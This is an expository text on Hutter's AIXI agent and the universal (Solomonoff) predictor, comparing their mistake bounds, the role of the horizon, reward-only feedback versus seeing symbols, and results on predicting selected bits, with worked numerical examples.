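Suppose a source emits independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.7. If the agent guesses 0, 1, 1, it receives the rewards 1, 0, 1 only if the symbols are 0, 0, 1, which has probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. If it guesses 1, 1, 1 instead, the same symbols produce the rewards 0, 0, 1, so those rewards also have probability 0.063. In general, flipping a guess and its reward together leaves the symbol unchanged, and therefore the probability too. Hutter calls this a symmetry of μ, and his proof depends on it.

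For any fixed guesses, each string of rewards corresponds to exactly one string of symbols, so the probabilities of all possible reward strings add up to one.

### Why the horizon drops out

AIμ maximises its total reward up to the final cycle m, whereas the informed predictor considers only the next symbol. In a prediction task, however, AIμ has no reason to give up an immediate reward for later ones.

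Suppose two steps remain, and the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.6. After a 1, the last symbol is a fair coin toss; after a 0, it is certain to be 0. The agent would therefore have an easier last step if the next symbol were 0. Should it guess 0 for that reason? Its expected total reward for each guess is:

guess 1: 0.6 × (1 + 0.5) + 0.4 × (0 + 1) = 1.3

guess 0: 0.6 × (0 + 0.5) + 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 1.1

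In each bracket, the first number is the immediate reward and the second is the expected reward from the last step. The last step contributes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7 in both lines, because guessing 0 doesn't make a 0 more likely. The lines differ only in the immediate reward, which averages 0.6 for one guess and 0.4 for the other.

The same thing happens at every step of every source. Let aₖ be the true probability of a 1 in step k, given the symbols so far. Let W₁ be the most that the agent can expect to collect after step k if zₖ turns out to be 1, and W₀ the most it can expect if zₖ turns out to be 0. Then the two guesses are worth

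guess 1: aₖ(1 + W₁) + (1 − aₖ)W₀

guess 0: aₖW₁ + (1 − aₖ)(1 + W₀).

Both lines contain aₖW₁ + (1 − aₖ)W₀. Without this common part, the expected reward is aₖ for guessing 1 and 1 − aₖ for guessing 0, so the agent guesses the more probable symbol, which is the informed predictor's rule. Under Hutter's conventions, the agent and the predictor also both choose 0 when aₖ is exactly ½.

The calculation assumes that W₁ and W₀ depend only on the symbols, not on the agent's guesses. Hutter proves this by working backwards from the end. After the last step, the future reward is zero whatever the agent has guessed. In the last step, the best expected reward is the larger of aₘ and 1 − aₘ, which depends only on the earlier symbols. If the claim is true for step k+1, then both lines above depend only on the symbols, so the claim is also true for step k.

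An agent that knows μ therefore makes the same guesses whether its horizon is one step or a thousand, and this holds even if the horizon changes from one step to the next.

This result follows from two facts about prediction. First, no guess changes the sequence. *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, a 2001 paper by Hutter, states, "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it." An environment of this kind is called passive, although the reward still depends on the guess. Second, no guess changes what the agent learns. It finds out zₖ whether its guess is right or wrong, so it never has to choose between earning a reward and gaining information.

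The second fact is easy to overlook because it can fail to hold even if the world doesn't change. Hutter contrasts prediction with searching for the lowest value of an unknown function. The function doesn't change, but each trial reveals its value only at the point tried. An agent that always picks the point with the best expected value may settle on the first good one it finds and never learn about better ones.

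### Total reward and mistakes

Each step brings either a reward of 1 or a mistake. Over m steps, the total reward plus the number of mistakes is therefore always m. Averaging over the sequences that μ generates gives

value = m − expected number of mistakes,

where the value of a policy is its expected total reward. This identity holds for every policy, good or bad.

For the informed agent, Hutter also derives it from the backward calculation. Its expected reward in step k is the larger of aₖ and 1 − aₖ, so its value from the first step on is

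V₁ = Σₖ E[max(aₖ, 1 − aₖ)] = m − Eₘ(Θμ),

where the sum runs from step 1 to step m and Eₘ(Θμ) is, as before, the informed predictor's expected number of mistakes.

In the earlier example of independent bits that are 1 with probability 0.7, the informed agent guesses 1 every time. Over 1,000 steps, it is wrong at each 0, so it has 300 expected mistakes and a value of 700. A single run will usually differ a little, since the standard deviation of the number of 0s is about 14. An agent that guesses 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, the losing strategy in the dice game, makes 420 mistakes on average and has a value of 580.

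For the same source, the agent's choice does not depend on the horizon. With a horizon of one, the agent compares an expected reward of 0.7 for guessing 1 with 0.3 for guessing 0. With a horizon of 1,000, the remaining 999 steps add 999 × 0.7 = 699.3 to each, giving 700 and 699.6, so the difference is still 0.4.

The identity holds for every policy, so any bound on mistakes gives a bound on value. In the earlier example with K(μ) = 100 bits, the informed predictor made 10,000 mistakes in 100,000 steps and the universal predictor made fewer than 1,736 more, leaving out the constant. As policies, they therefore have values of 90,000 and more than 88,264, respectively. So there is a policy that doesn't depend on μ and still comes close to the informed agent's value on every computable source, once the sequence is long enough. Hutter also makes this point, and adds that AIXI follows a different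 policy.

### Losses other than mistakes

In many tasks, some mistakes are worse than others. Such a task specifies a loss for each combination of symbol and action, and the reward is the negative of that loss. Maximising the total reward then minimises the total loss. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, the reward can instead be 1 minus the loss, which satisfies AIXI's requirement that rewards be non-negative. Adding 1 to the reward in every step doesn't change which actions AIXI chooses, and the value becomes m minus the expected total loss. Counting mistakes is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one.

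Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds* also allows losses in any other bounded range. In its dice game, the player gains $2 for a right call and loses $3 for a wrong one. Adding 3 to both payoffs gives rewards of 5 and 0, which are five times the usual 1 and 0, so the informed agent names the same colours as before.

Lopsided losses move the threshold at which the best action changes, as in the umbrella example. Write ℓ(z, y) for the loss if the symbol is z and the action is y. For two symbols and two actions, Hutter gives the rule of choosing action 1 when the probability of a 1 exceeds

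γ = (ℓ(0,1) − ℓ(0,0)) / (ℓ(0,1) − ℓ(0,0) + ℓ(1,0) − ℓ(1,1)).

The numerator is the extra loss from choosing action 1 when the next symbol is 0. The denominator is the numerator plus the extra loss from choosing action 0 when the next symbol is 1. If both extra losses are 1, as when the loss counts mistakes, γ is ½. With rain as symbol 1 and taking the umbrella as action 1, the extra losses are 0.1 and 0.7, so γ is 0.1/0.8, the one eighth found earlier.

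Suppose it rains on each of 1,000 days independently with probability 0.3, and two agents both know this distribution μ. The agent rewarded for correct forecasts predicts sunshine every day and has a value of 700. The agent rewarded with 1 minus the umbrella loss carries the umbrella every day. Its expected loss is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.16 a day, so its value is 840. Wearing sunglasses every day would give it an expected loss of 0.3 a day and a value of 700.

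The horizon still doesn't affect which action is best, because adding a loss table doesn't let the current action influence later symbols. The loss may also change over time or depend on past symbols. For example, it can be zero in steps where no prediction is wanted. The reward then gives no information about the symbol in those steps, so the environment has to show it as an observation.

The loss must not depend on earlier actions. If swapping sunglasses for an umbrella meant an extra trip home, today's choice would affect tomorrow's loss, and the agent would have to plan ahead even though its actions did not affect the weather.

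### What the equivalence assumes about the reward

The predictor's rule includes a loss table that someone has to specify in advance. The agent's formula has no such table, only rewards that arrive as inputs, and the environment determines how those rewards depend on symbols and actions. Hutter uses this to cover tasks with an unknown loss by making the loss part of the input and letting μ give positive probability only to inputs in which the loss has the correct value.

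In the prediction task, each reward depends on whether the guess matched a hidden sequence. An agent that knows this learns from every reward what the other guess would have earned. If it guesses 1 and receives 1, a guess of 0 would have earned 0. So the probability that a guess of 1 earns a reward of 1 and the probability that a guess of 0 does always add up to one.

An environment that gives a reward of 1 for every output breaks this rule, because both guesses are certain to be rewarded and no hidden sequence could produce that. AIμ never has to consider such an environment, because its μ comes from a distribution over sequences and so follows the rule. AIXI's prior does include it, along with many other environments in which the reward for one guess gives no information about the reward for the other, so the equivalence proved for AIμ does not carry over to AIXI.

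## How many mistakes does AIXI make when the source is unknown?

If a K-bit program computes a sequence, the known bound for AIXI is about 2^K mistakes, while the universal predictor makes at most about K. For K = 20, these bounds are about a million and about 20. Hutter proved AIXI's bound in 2000, but only for noise-free sequences and an agent with a horizon of one. He expects the true number of mistakes to be proportional to K, but he couldn't prove it.

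### Environments with no hidden sequence

Under μ, the probability that a guess of 0 is wrong equals the probability that a guess of 1 is correct. AIXI's prior generally lacks this symmetry because it covers every program that turns guesses into rewards, and many of those programs don't compare the guess with a hidden symbol.

A small made-up prior shows the effect. It contains only four programs:

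| Program | Weight | Reward for guess 0 | Reward for guess 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The symbol is always 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| The symbol is always 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| No guess earns a reward | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Every guess earns a reward | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

After a guess of 0, the probability of no reward is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. After a guess of 1, the probability of a reward is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the prior contained only the first two programs, with equal weights, both probabilities would be 0.5.

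The asymmetry also affects what the agent learns. Suppose the first symbol is 1. If the agent guesses 1, it gets a reward, and the two programs that still fit both reward guessing 1 again, so the agent is certain that 1 is a good guess. If it guesses 0, it gets no reward, and the programs that still fit are "the symbol is always 1" and "no guess earns a reward". These have equal weights, so the agent gives a guess of 1 only an even chance of a reward. AIXI's conclusions therefore depend partly on its own guess, whereas the universal predictor would see the symbol 1 in both cases and draw the same conclusion.

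With only four programs, the agent still guesses 1 next in both cases. With all the programs in the universal prior, the two histories could lead to different guesses, and the proof that AIμ copies the informed predictor no longer applies. Hutter expects the symmetry to return "in some sense" in the long run, because ξ converges to μ, which is symmetric. He found this hard to prove rigorously, so he turned to a special case.

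### The bound of 2^K

In the special case, the sequence z is deterministic and has complexity K. The agent receives only rewards and has a horizon of one, so it picks the guess that is more likely to earn an immediate reward. Hutter considers this horizon sufficient for prediction, since the reward in each step depends only on the current guess, but he calls it unsatisfactory for AIXI in general, which should use the same horizon for every kind of task.

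As with the predictor, the proof tracks how much of the prior weight remains. Let Wₖ be the total weight of the programs that fit the first k guesses and rewards, so Wₖ = ξ(r₁…rₖ | y₁…yₖ). For each possible guess y in step k, let Pₖ(y) be the total weight of the programs that fit the past and would answer y with a reward of 1. The agent chooses the y with the larger Pₖ(y).

One program in the prior is the true environment. It computes zₖ, compares it with the guess, and gives a reward of 1 if they match. This takes the K bits of the program for z plus some constant number of bits, c, for the comparison. Its weight is therefore at least

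α = 2^(−K−c).

The true program always gives the correct reward, whatever the agent guesses, so it stays in the total for ever.

Now suppose that guess k is wrong, so yₖ ≠ zₖ. The true program would have given a reward for the other guess, zₖ, which means that Pₖ(zₖ) is at least α. But the agent chose yₖ, so the weight behind yₖ was at least as large:

Pₖ(yₖ) ≥ Pₖ(zₖ) ≥ α.

The agent then receives a reward of 0. Every program behind yₖ would have given a reward of 1, so all of them drop out of the total, and

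Wₖ ≤ Wₖ₋₁ − Pₖ(yₖ) ≤ Wₖ₋₁ − α.

The first relation is an inequality because some programs never produce an answer, and their weight is lost too. After a correct guess the total may also fall, but it can't rise. It starts at 1 or less and never becomes negative, so there is room for at most 1/α subtractions of α. The number of mistakes m therefore satisfies

m ≤ 1/α = 2^(K+c).

Hutter also explains the proof by counting programs. Each wrong guess eliminates at least one program of about K bits or fewer, because the true program would have outweighed anything longer, and there are only about 2^K programs that short. This explanation is useful but not exact, because the argument is about total weight, which many longer programs could also supply.

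Since the bound is finite, AIXI eventually stops making mistakes on any computable sequence, but this may take a very long time. If K = 20 and we ignore the constant, the bound doesn't guarantee that AIXI does better than tossing a coin, which is right half the time on average, until it has made about 2.1 million guesses. It guarantees a mistake rate of 1 per cent only after about 100 million guesses, while the universal predictor's bound guarantees the same rate after 2,000.

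The constant also matters more for AIXI, because it is in the exponent of AIXI's bound but is only added to the predictor's. If the constant is 10 in both cases, the bounds for K = 20 are 30 mistakes for the predictor and about 1.07 billion for AIXI.

### Why a mistake may teach AIXI so little

The universal predictor loses at least half of the remaining weight with each mistake because it divides that weight only once, between the two possible next symbols.

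AIXI divides the remaining weight in two separate ways, one for each guess:

weight for (guess 0, reward 0) + weight for (guess 0, reward 1) ≤ Wₖ₋₁

weight for (guess 1, reward 0) + weight for (guess 1, reward 1) ≤ Wₖ₋₁.

It then compares the second term of the first line with the second term of the second line. Hutter points out that the sum of these two terms has no fixed relation to the total. Both terms can be close to the total, if most programs reward any guess, or close to zero, if most programs reward neither guess. In the second case, the agent picks the larger of two tiny weights, and a wrong guess removes only that weight.

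When K = 20, the proof for AIXI guarantees only that each mistake removes about a millionth of the original weight, so 99.998 per cent of the weight may remain after twenty mistakes. The predictor has less than a millionth of its original weight left after the same number of mistakes.

The universal prior contains programs that keep the total weight high in this way. One of them never gives a reward, and it is presumably very short. If it is 5 bits long, its weight is 1/32. As long as the agent has guessed wrong at every step, this program fits the whole history, so the total weight is at least 1/32. At most five of those mistakes can therefore have halved the total, however many the agent has made. After a long run of mistakes, the agent may well assign a low probability to reward whatever it does, and its choice then depends on the small weights of the remaining programs.

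The predictor and the agent can also differ in how much information they gain from a mistake. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* describes K, for a deterministic sequence, as the number of bits of information in the whole sequence. The universal predictor gives the correct symbol a probability of at most ½ whenever it guesses wrong, so it gains at least one bit from each mistake, and about K mistakes give it all the information in the sequence. But if an agent gives its guess a one-in-a-million chance of a reward and no reward comes, it gains only about 1.4 millionths of a bit, because it had given that outcome a probability of 0.999999.

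### An example with as many mistakes as the proof allows

The following class of environments is made up for illustration and isn't one of Hutter's examples. It shows that an agent with AIXI's decision rule and a bad enough prior can make as many mistakes as the subtraction argument allows.

The true environment rewards a guess of 1 at every step and never rewards a guess of 0, so the hidden sequence is 1111…. The prior also contains N rival environments, numbered 1 to N, each with slightly more prior weight than the true one. Rival j gives no reward before step j. At step j, it rewards a guess of 0 but not a guess of 1. Its rewards after step j don't matter.

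With N = 3, let the true environment have a weight of 0.22 and each rival a weight of 0.26. An agent with a horizon of one then behaves as follows:

| Step | Remaining weight | Weight behind guess 0 | Weight behind guess 1 | Guess | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 |

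At step 1, only rival 1 rewards a guess of 0, and only the true environment rewards a guess of 1. Rival 1 has more weight than the true environment, so the agent guesses 0 and gets no reward. This rules out rival 1, but not rivals 2 and 3, which give no reward at step 1 for either guess, or the true environment, in which 0 is wrong. The same happens with rival 2 at step 2 and rival 3 at step 3. From step 4 onwards, the agent always guesses correctly.

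If the true environment has N rivals, the agent makes N mistakes, while a predictor that chooses among N + 1 equally weighted candidate sequences makes at most log₂(N + 1). For example, with 1,048,575 rivals, the class has 2^20 members and the true environment has a weight of just under 2^(−20). The agent then guesses wrong 1,048,575 times in a row, while the predictor makes at most 20 mistakes.

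The agent could end its losing run at any time by guessing 1 once. Only the true environment rewards that guess, so a single reward would eliminate every rival environment. But an agent with a horizon of one has no reason to try this, because it doesn't value information that will help it later. Whether a longer horizon would help is a separate question about planning ahead.

Even so, the agent's guess at each step is the one more likely to be rewarded under its own prior, averaged over the environments that still fit. The predictor does better on 1111… because it never considers the rivals. If one of the rivals were true, the agent would earn a reward at step j that always guessing 1 would miss.

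Hutter's bound is therefore the best possible for a decision rule of this kind when any prior is allowed. It could still be far from the best possible for the universal prior. For every program that rewards only guess 0 at step j, the universal prior also includes one that rewards only guess 1 at step j and is at most a constant number of bits longer. The sequence 1111… also has a very short program, and not many rivals can individually outweigh it, because a rival generally has to contain the number j and fewer than 2^K programs are shorter than K bits.

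### Accurate beliefs and wrong guesses

AIXI's prior converges to the true distribution, which seems to offer a way around the proof. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, shows that Solomonoff's theorem carries over to this prior. Along the agent's actual history, the expected sum of squared differences between ξ and μ, counting every possible input, stays below K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. The bound also holds in noisy environments, and the agent's outputs do not complicate his proof because they are only conditions in the probabilities.

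But the theorem guarantees convergence only for the outputs that the agent actually makes. To choose between two guesses, the agent also needs to know what would happen if it made the other one, and Hutter notes that nothing guarantees convergence for that prediction.

The example with a million rivals shows how large the gap can be. At step 1, the agent believes that guessing 0 has about a one in a million chance of earning a reward. The true probability is zero, so this belief is almost perfect. The agent believes that guessing 1 has a slightly smaller chance, although the true probability is 1. This second belief is almost completely wrong, but the agent never guesses 1 and so never finds out.

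Over the whole losing run, the squared differences for the guesses made add up to about 1.3, counting both possible rewards. The theorem allows 13.9 for a true environment with this weight, so the agent satisfies it while getting every guess wrong. The probabilities of reward that the agent assigns to its own guesses add up to about 13.4 expected rewards over the million steps, but it receives none.

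Hutter is somewhat reassured that a similar gap exists in sequence prediction, where good bounds still hold. For two symbols, however, the predictor's gap is much smaller. Its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to at most one, and in the long run to nearly one, so it can't be right about one symbol and badly wrong about the other. Its disagreements with the informed predictor therefore cause little extra loss in the long run, whereas in the example with rivals each wrong guess loses the agent a full reward.

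One can rule out the problem by assuming that the environment is what Hutter calls uniform. In a uniform environment, the error in AIXI's beliefs about any alternative output is at most a fixed constant times the error for the output it actually makes, so AIXI learns about the alternatives as it learns about its own choices. Hutter states that with a bounded horizon, the share of steps in which AIXI chooses differently from AIμ on the same history then tends to zero, with each difference weighted by the reward it loses. But he adds that some relevant environments aren't uniform. In the example, the error for the alternative guess at step 1 is about a million times the error for the guess made, and a larger N would increase this factor.

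The gap between AIXI's beliefs about the guesses it makes and its beliefs about the alternatives is also an obstacle to proving a bound for noisy sources. The subtraction argument relied on a true program that keeps its full weight forever. If μ is noisy, its contribution shrinks as the history grows, as in the halving argument, so there is no fixed α to subtract. Relative entropy solved this problem for the universal predictor, but for AIXI it covers only the guesses actually made.

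### What a passive prior changes

The rivals in the example aren't passive environments, which compare each guess with a sequence that the guesses can't affect. Before step j, rival j rewards neither guess, while in a prediction task exactly one of the two guesses is right. So suppose that AIXI's prior contained only passive environments.

The weight behind a guess of 0 would then be the total weight of the explanations in which the next symbol is 0, and likewise for a guess of 1. The universal predictor compares the same two weights. They split the remaining weight between them, so a mistake again removes at least half of it. The horizon makes no difference either, because the calculation that removed it for AIμ used only the symmetry between guesses and rewards, which every mixture of passive environments has.

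Hutter states this reduction in his 2003 account of AIXI. If the class contains all effective passive environments, the agent becomes the universal predictor, and all the predictor's bounds on mistakes and losses apply to it. This also covers the noisy case.

The disadvantage is that someone has to know beforehand that the task is prediction. An agent with such a prior gives zero probability to chess, where its moves affect the replies. Hutter therefore treats restricted priors as a separate line of research, with a different agent for each class of environments. AIXI is meant to be one agent for all of them, so it would have to learn that its guesses don't affect the sequence.

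Rewards alone can never confirm to AIXI that there is a hidden sequence and that a reward means a match. The universal prior favours this hypothesis because its description is short, but any record of binary guesses and rewards that fits some hidden sequence also fits environments in which the guess not made would have earned a different reward from the one that sequence implies. The assumption of a passive environment is about how the rewards for the two possible guesses are related, and the agent sees only one of those rewards at each step.

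Hutter mentions another change to the prior, which would treat the agent's outputs as random too. This definition would start from a universal prior over whole histories, including outputs, and condition on the outputs to get the probabilities of the inputs. He says it is the only alternative definition he hadn't ruled out, but he doesn't claim that it leads to a better bound.

### Is the true number closer to K?

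Hutter writes that AIXI would not be good enough for realistic applications if the 2^K bound were sharp. He has "the strong feeling (but only weak arguments)" that a bound proportional to K exists, and suggests that his method of proof may be the wrong one for finding it.

One of his arguments is that the two decision rules look alike. The predictor chooses the symbol z with the largest ξ(past, z), and the agent chooses the guess y with the largest ξ(past, y followed by a reward of 1). This similarity can't be enough on its own, because the agent in the example with N rivals uses the same rule and still makes N mistakes. A proof would have to use something specific to the universal prior, such as the mirror images of the rivals.

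His other argument is that he could not construct a sequence on which AIXI makes more than about K mistakes. This is some evidence, but such a sequence would be hard to find even if many existed. The universal prior is uncomputable, so one can't run AIXI on candidate sequences and count its mistakes. One would instead have to prove which of two infinite sums is larger at each of a great many steps.

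The number of symbols also matters. Hutter gives an example with a large set of possible outputs in which no agent can guarantee fewer than about 2^K mistakes, so no proof of the better bound can cover alphabets of every size.

We can restate the disagreement between the two bounds as a question about the complexity of a single sequence. An adversary who knows AIXI's guesses can always write the opposite symbol. If the first n symbols of this sequence are followed by 0s forever, the result is computable, and AIXI makes at least n mistakes on it. If the number of mistakes is at most proportional to the complexity K of the result, then K must grow at least in proportion to n. The proven bound only requires K to be at least about log₂ n bits, which is about 20 bits for a million symbols.

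For the universal predictor, the corresponding sequence needs about n bits, because of the halving argument. For AIXI, the number of bits could be anywhere between log₂ n and n. The adversary's rule is short, but it can't be written as a program, because no program can compute AIXI's guesses. Hutter's conjecture would be false if a program could reproduce the first n symbols using only a few extra bits, for example a number proportional to log₂ n.

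Hutter also expects a weaker result, which would cover noisy sources. He calls an environment pseudo-passive if AIXI's expected total reward falls short of the best possible by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of steps. He expects every environment whose sequence the agent can't influence to be pseudo-passive. For deterministic sequences and a horizon of one, this follows from the 2^K bound, since a finite number of mistakes becomes negligible as the number of steps grows. For noisy sources, it would mean that AIXI's mistake rate approaches the informed predictor's, but it wouldn't bound how long this takes.

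Neither expectation had been proved nine years after the original paper. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) lists the use of AIXI for prediction as an unsolved question and calls it important for the theory of universal agents. The only progress he reports is a first weak bound "in a very restricted setting", from his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. No proof or counterexample seems to have appeared since, though the later literature on AIXI may contain one.

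## What feedback and side information does each of them need?

On a prediction task, AIXI learns about the hidden sequence only through its rewards, while the universal predictor sees each symbol after guessing it. When the symbols are bits, both kinds of feedback carry the same information, but with a larger alphabet the agent learns very little from a reward of 0. In classification, where only the labels matter, a prior of the kind AIXI uses has a better guarantee than the plain universal prior.

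### Seeing the symbol or only the reward

Learning that a guess was wrong reveals the next symbol if it is a bit, but leaves 25 possibilities if it is one of 26 letters. If all the letters are equally likely, seeing the right one provides 4.7 bits of information, while learning that a guess was wrong provides less than 0.06 bits.

The halving argument also bounds the number of mistakes when an agent learns only whether its guess was right. An agent whose prior contains only passive environments knows that a reward means a match. It guesses the letter with the largest share of the remaining weight, which is at least 1/26 of the total. A wrong guess eliminates that share, leaving at most 25/26 of the weight. The program for the true sequence keeps its weight of 2^(−K), so the number of mistakes m must satisfy (25/26)^m ≥ 2^(−K). For K = 20 that allows at most 353 mistakes, compared with 20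 for a predictor that sees each letter.

With an alphabet of A letters, the same calculation gives a bound of at most about 0.7 × A × K. Reward-only feedback therefore multiplies the bound by roughly the size of the alphabet. This is a moderate increase for 26 letters, but the alphabet can be much larger.

### One rewarded output among many

Hutter gives an example with about 2^K possible outputs. One output, y*, earns a reward of 1 in every cycle, and all the others earn 0.

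Suppose there are N = 65,536 possible outputs. An agent that doesn't know y* can only try them one at a time. Whatever order it follows, y* could come last, after 65,535 wrong guesses. If the order is random, the agent makes about 32,768 wrong guesses on average. Even these figures assume that the agent knows the rules and never repeats a failed guess.

A predictor in the same situation receives the constant sequence y*y*y*…. Its first guess is almost certainly wrong, but it then receives y* and only has to predict that the sequence will stay constant, so it makes about one mistake. Receiving y* once provides 16 bits of information, while the agent's first wrong guess provides about 0.00002 bits.

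The example also limits the bounds anyone can prove for agents in general. Since 65,536 is 2^16, most of the outputs have no description much shorter than 16 bits. Hutter restricts the class to outputs with a complexity of about log₂ N, which still leaves N of them, up to a constant factor. Each of these environments has a K of about 16, and for any agent, at least one of them leads to about 2^16 mistakes. A bound that depends only on K must cover that worst case, so it can't be much lower than 2^K. AIXI's upper bound is also about 2^K, and its proof works for any number of outputs, so 2^K is the best general bound in terms of K alone, up to a constant factor.

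Hutter doesn't count this against AIXI, because no other agent without prior knowledge of y* could do better. He concedes that the bound is useless in practice, since an agent runs for far fewer than 2^K cycles. A useful bound has to depend on a further property of the environment or apply to a narrower class of environments. Binary prediction may be such a class. The example doesn't rule out a much better bound for it, because with only two outputs, an agent that knows the rules finds the rewarded one after at most one wrong guess.

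Better feedback can also remove the problem. If the agent spells out its guess as 16 bits and receives a reward for each correct bit, it finds y* after at most 16 wrong guesses. For chess, Hutter suggests that a teacher reward roughly the better half of the agent's moves and adjust the standard as the agent improves. Each reward then carries close to one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no signal can carry. The teacher has to show examples to provide more.

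### Learning from labelled examples

In Hutter's version of supervised learning, each observation consists of an item and either its label or a question mark. The agent outputs a label and receives a reward of 1 if the label is right. One of his examples has 18 objects, which differ in size, colour and shape. An object can have several right labels, so "big", "red" and "circle" would each earn a reward for a big red circle. The agent has to answer even when the observation includes a label, and it can earn the reward by copying that label.

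AIXI's formula has no special rule for using examples, but Hutter argues that AIXI would still learn from them. Any program that stays in AIXI's prior has to reproduce the observations so far, including the examples. If the examples come from a computable distribution, the shortest programs for a long list of them should use that distribution, and so contain in some form the relation between items and their right labels. AIXI doesn't need rewards to learn this relation, and an example can supply many bits at once.

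AIXI still has to learn that the reward depends on whether its answer agrees with R. A program that already contains R needs only a short extension to look up the item and compare the answer with the labels that R allows. The length of this extension doesn't depend on R's complexity, so a few bits of information from the rewards should be enough.

Without examples, the observations contain only items and question marks, and R doesn't help to describe them. The agent must then learn all K(R) bits of R from the rewards. That takes at least about K(R) cycles, and usually many more, because early rewards are mostly 0 and carry much less than one bit each.

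As a rough example, suppose each of the 18 objects has an arbitrary yes-or-no label, so that R takes about 18 bits, and the checking rule takes another 10. A bound of 2^K would then allow 2^28 mistakes, or about 268 million. Once the agent has seen all 18 labels, only the 10 bits of the checking rule remain unknown, and the same kind of bound would allow 1,024 mistakes. Hutter suggests more generally that, after enough informative observations, a weak bound can use the complexity of the environment given the history so far in place of K.

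Only part of the argument is proved. The convergence theorem for AIXI's prior covers observations as well as rewards, so AIXI's probabilities for the next example become accurate. Hutter offers the remaining steps as "some motivation" for what he expects. He doesn't prove that the dominant programs contain R in a form that a short extension can reuse, and he assumes that the agent's own outputs don't interfere with this. He also requires the distribution of examples to have a separability property that he doesn't specify.

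He also doesn't prove that AIXI would then choose the right labels. AIXI could predict every example well and still be wrong about the reward for a label it has never tried. The 2^K bound doesn't help here, because it doesn't cover tasks with observations.

In binary prediction, an agent can work out the bit from its guess and the reward only if it knows what the reward means, and AIXI has to learn that. AIXI might make fewer mistakes if the environment also showed the bit, because the programs in its prior would then have to reproduce the sequence itself. Hutter treats the two versions as equivalent and doesn't give a separate bound for the one with visible bits.

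### When only some symbols matter

A predictor can also learn to classify if it is given a single sequence in which each item is followed by its label. It predicts the next symbol as usual. But the plain universal predictor then has to model the items as well as the labels, and its bounds depend on the complexity of the whole source.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of classifying video files as black-and-white or colour films. The classification rule is probably simple, but any realistic distribution over films is very complex. If describing the rule takes 1,000 bits and describing the distribution takes a billion, the standard bound is about a billion, even though almost none of that complexity concerns the labels. If the items follow no computable distribution, Solomonoff's theorem doesn't apply.

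The simplest case is a sequence like 00 11 00 00 11 00…, in which the first symbol of each pair is arbitrary and the second repeats it. Hutter asked in his 2005 book whether Solomonoff induction would learn this pattern, and *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proved that it does. The result applies to any computable rule that uses the symbols so far to either predict the next one or abstain. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all of them are right, then the universal probability of the correct symbol tends to 1 at the places where the rule predicts. The other symbols can be anything, even uncomputable.

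The proof uses the programs whose output first breaks the rule at a given place. Since the rule is computable, one can run such a program and cut off its output at the first violation. No string that ends in its first violation is the beginning of another such string, so the programs with shortened output behave like self-delimiting programs that each print one finite string. Their total weight is therefore at most about 2^(−K(s)), where s is the string that ends in the wrong symbol. The correct continuation also gets weight from programs that keep printing. Along any infinite sequence, the universal prior of the first n symbols, x, eventually exceeds 2^(−K(x)) by any given factor, so the wrong symbol's share tends to zero.

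For this last fact, Lattimore and colleagues relied on an unpublished result that four other mathematicians had shared privately in 2010. Bauwens and Kuznetsov couldn't find a public version, but they proved the same conclusion without it.

The result requires normalising the probabilities by dividing ξ(z0) and ξ(z1) by their sum instead of by ξ(z). Lattimore and colleagues show that without this step, the probability of the repeated symbol can fail to converge to 1, even for the doubled sequence. This surprised them because the earlier results on Solomonoff induction hold with or without normalisation.

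The counterexample uses strings after which hardly any program prints another symbol. To construct one, we fix a threshold of 2^(−n) and approximate ξ from below. Whenever the weight of one continuation passes the threshold, we extend the string by the other symbol. Each extension discards at least 2^(−n) of the weight, so the process must end, and then neither continuation of the final string z has more than 2^(−n). But n alone is enough to describe the process, so ξ(z) is at least about 2^(−K(n)). For n = 100 this is about 2^(−12), and programs that continue after z account for only about 2^(−87) of that weight, apart from constants. The unnormalised probabilities of 0 and 1 after z are therefore both close to zero.

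The universal predictor's guesses don't depend on normalisation, because dividing both values by the same number doesn't change which is larger. From some point on, it therefore correctly guesses every symbol that the rule determines.

The theorem requires the rule to output a signal when it abstains. For example, if a sequence records which programs halt, with a 1 for each program that does, a rule could run each program and predict 1 if it halts. This rule would never make a wrong prediction, but it would run forever on programs that never halt, without signaling an abstention. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for rules of this kind.

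### How quickly the errors shrink

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Lattimore and colleagues thought that the errors at the selected places, measured by the normalised probability of the wrong symbol, might add up to at most a constant times the complexity of the rule, as they do for a fully computable sequence.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that no such bound exists, even for a classifier that labels everything 0. For infinitely many N, there is a list of N items on which the total error on the labels is at least a constant times log N/(log log N)². This expression grows very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 1 for a million labels and about 10 for 2^1000 labels.

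The sum of the squared errors, however, stays bounded, and so does the sum for any power greater than 1. The universal predictor guesses wrong only if the error is at least ½, so each mistake adds at least ¼ to the sum of squares. The number of mistakes on the labels is therefore bounded even when the sum of the errors is not. This bound doesn't apply to a randomiser, because its expected number of mistakes is the sum of the errors.

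Bauwens and Kuznetsov study a game between Alice and Bob to see why the first power differs from the others. Alice spreads a total weight of at most 1 over finite strings. The weight on a string represents the programs that follow the rule up to that point and then break it. Bob sends one unit of probability down the tree of possible sequences, dividing it at each branch. The error at each string is Alice's weight divided by Bob's probability.

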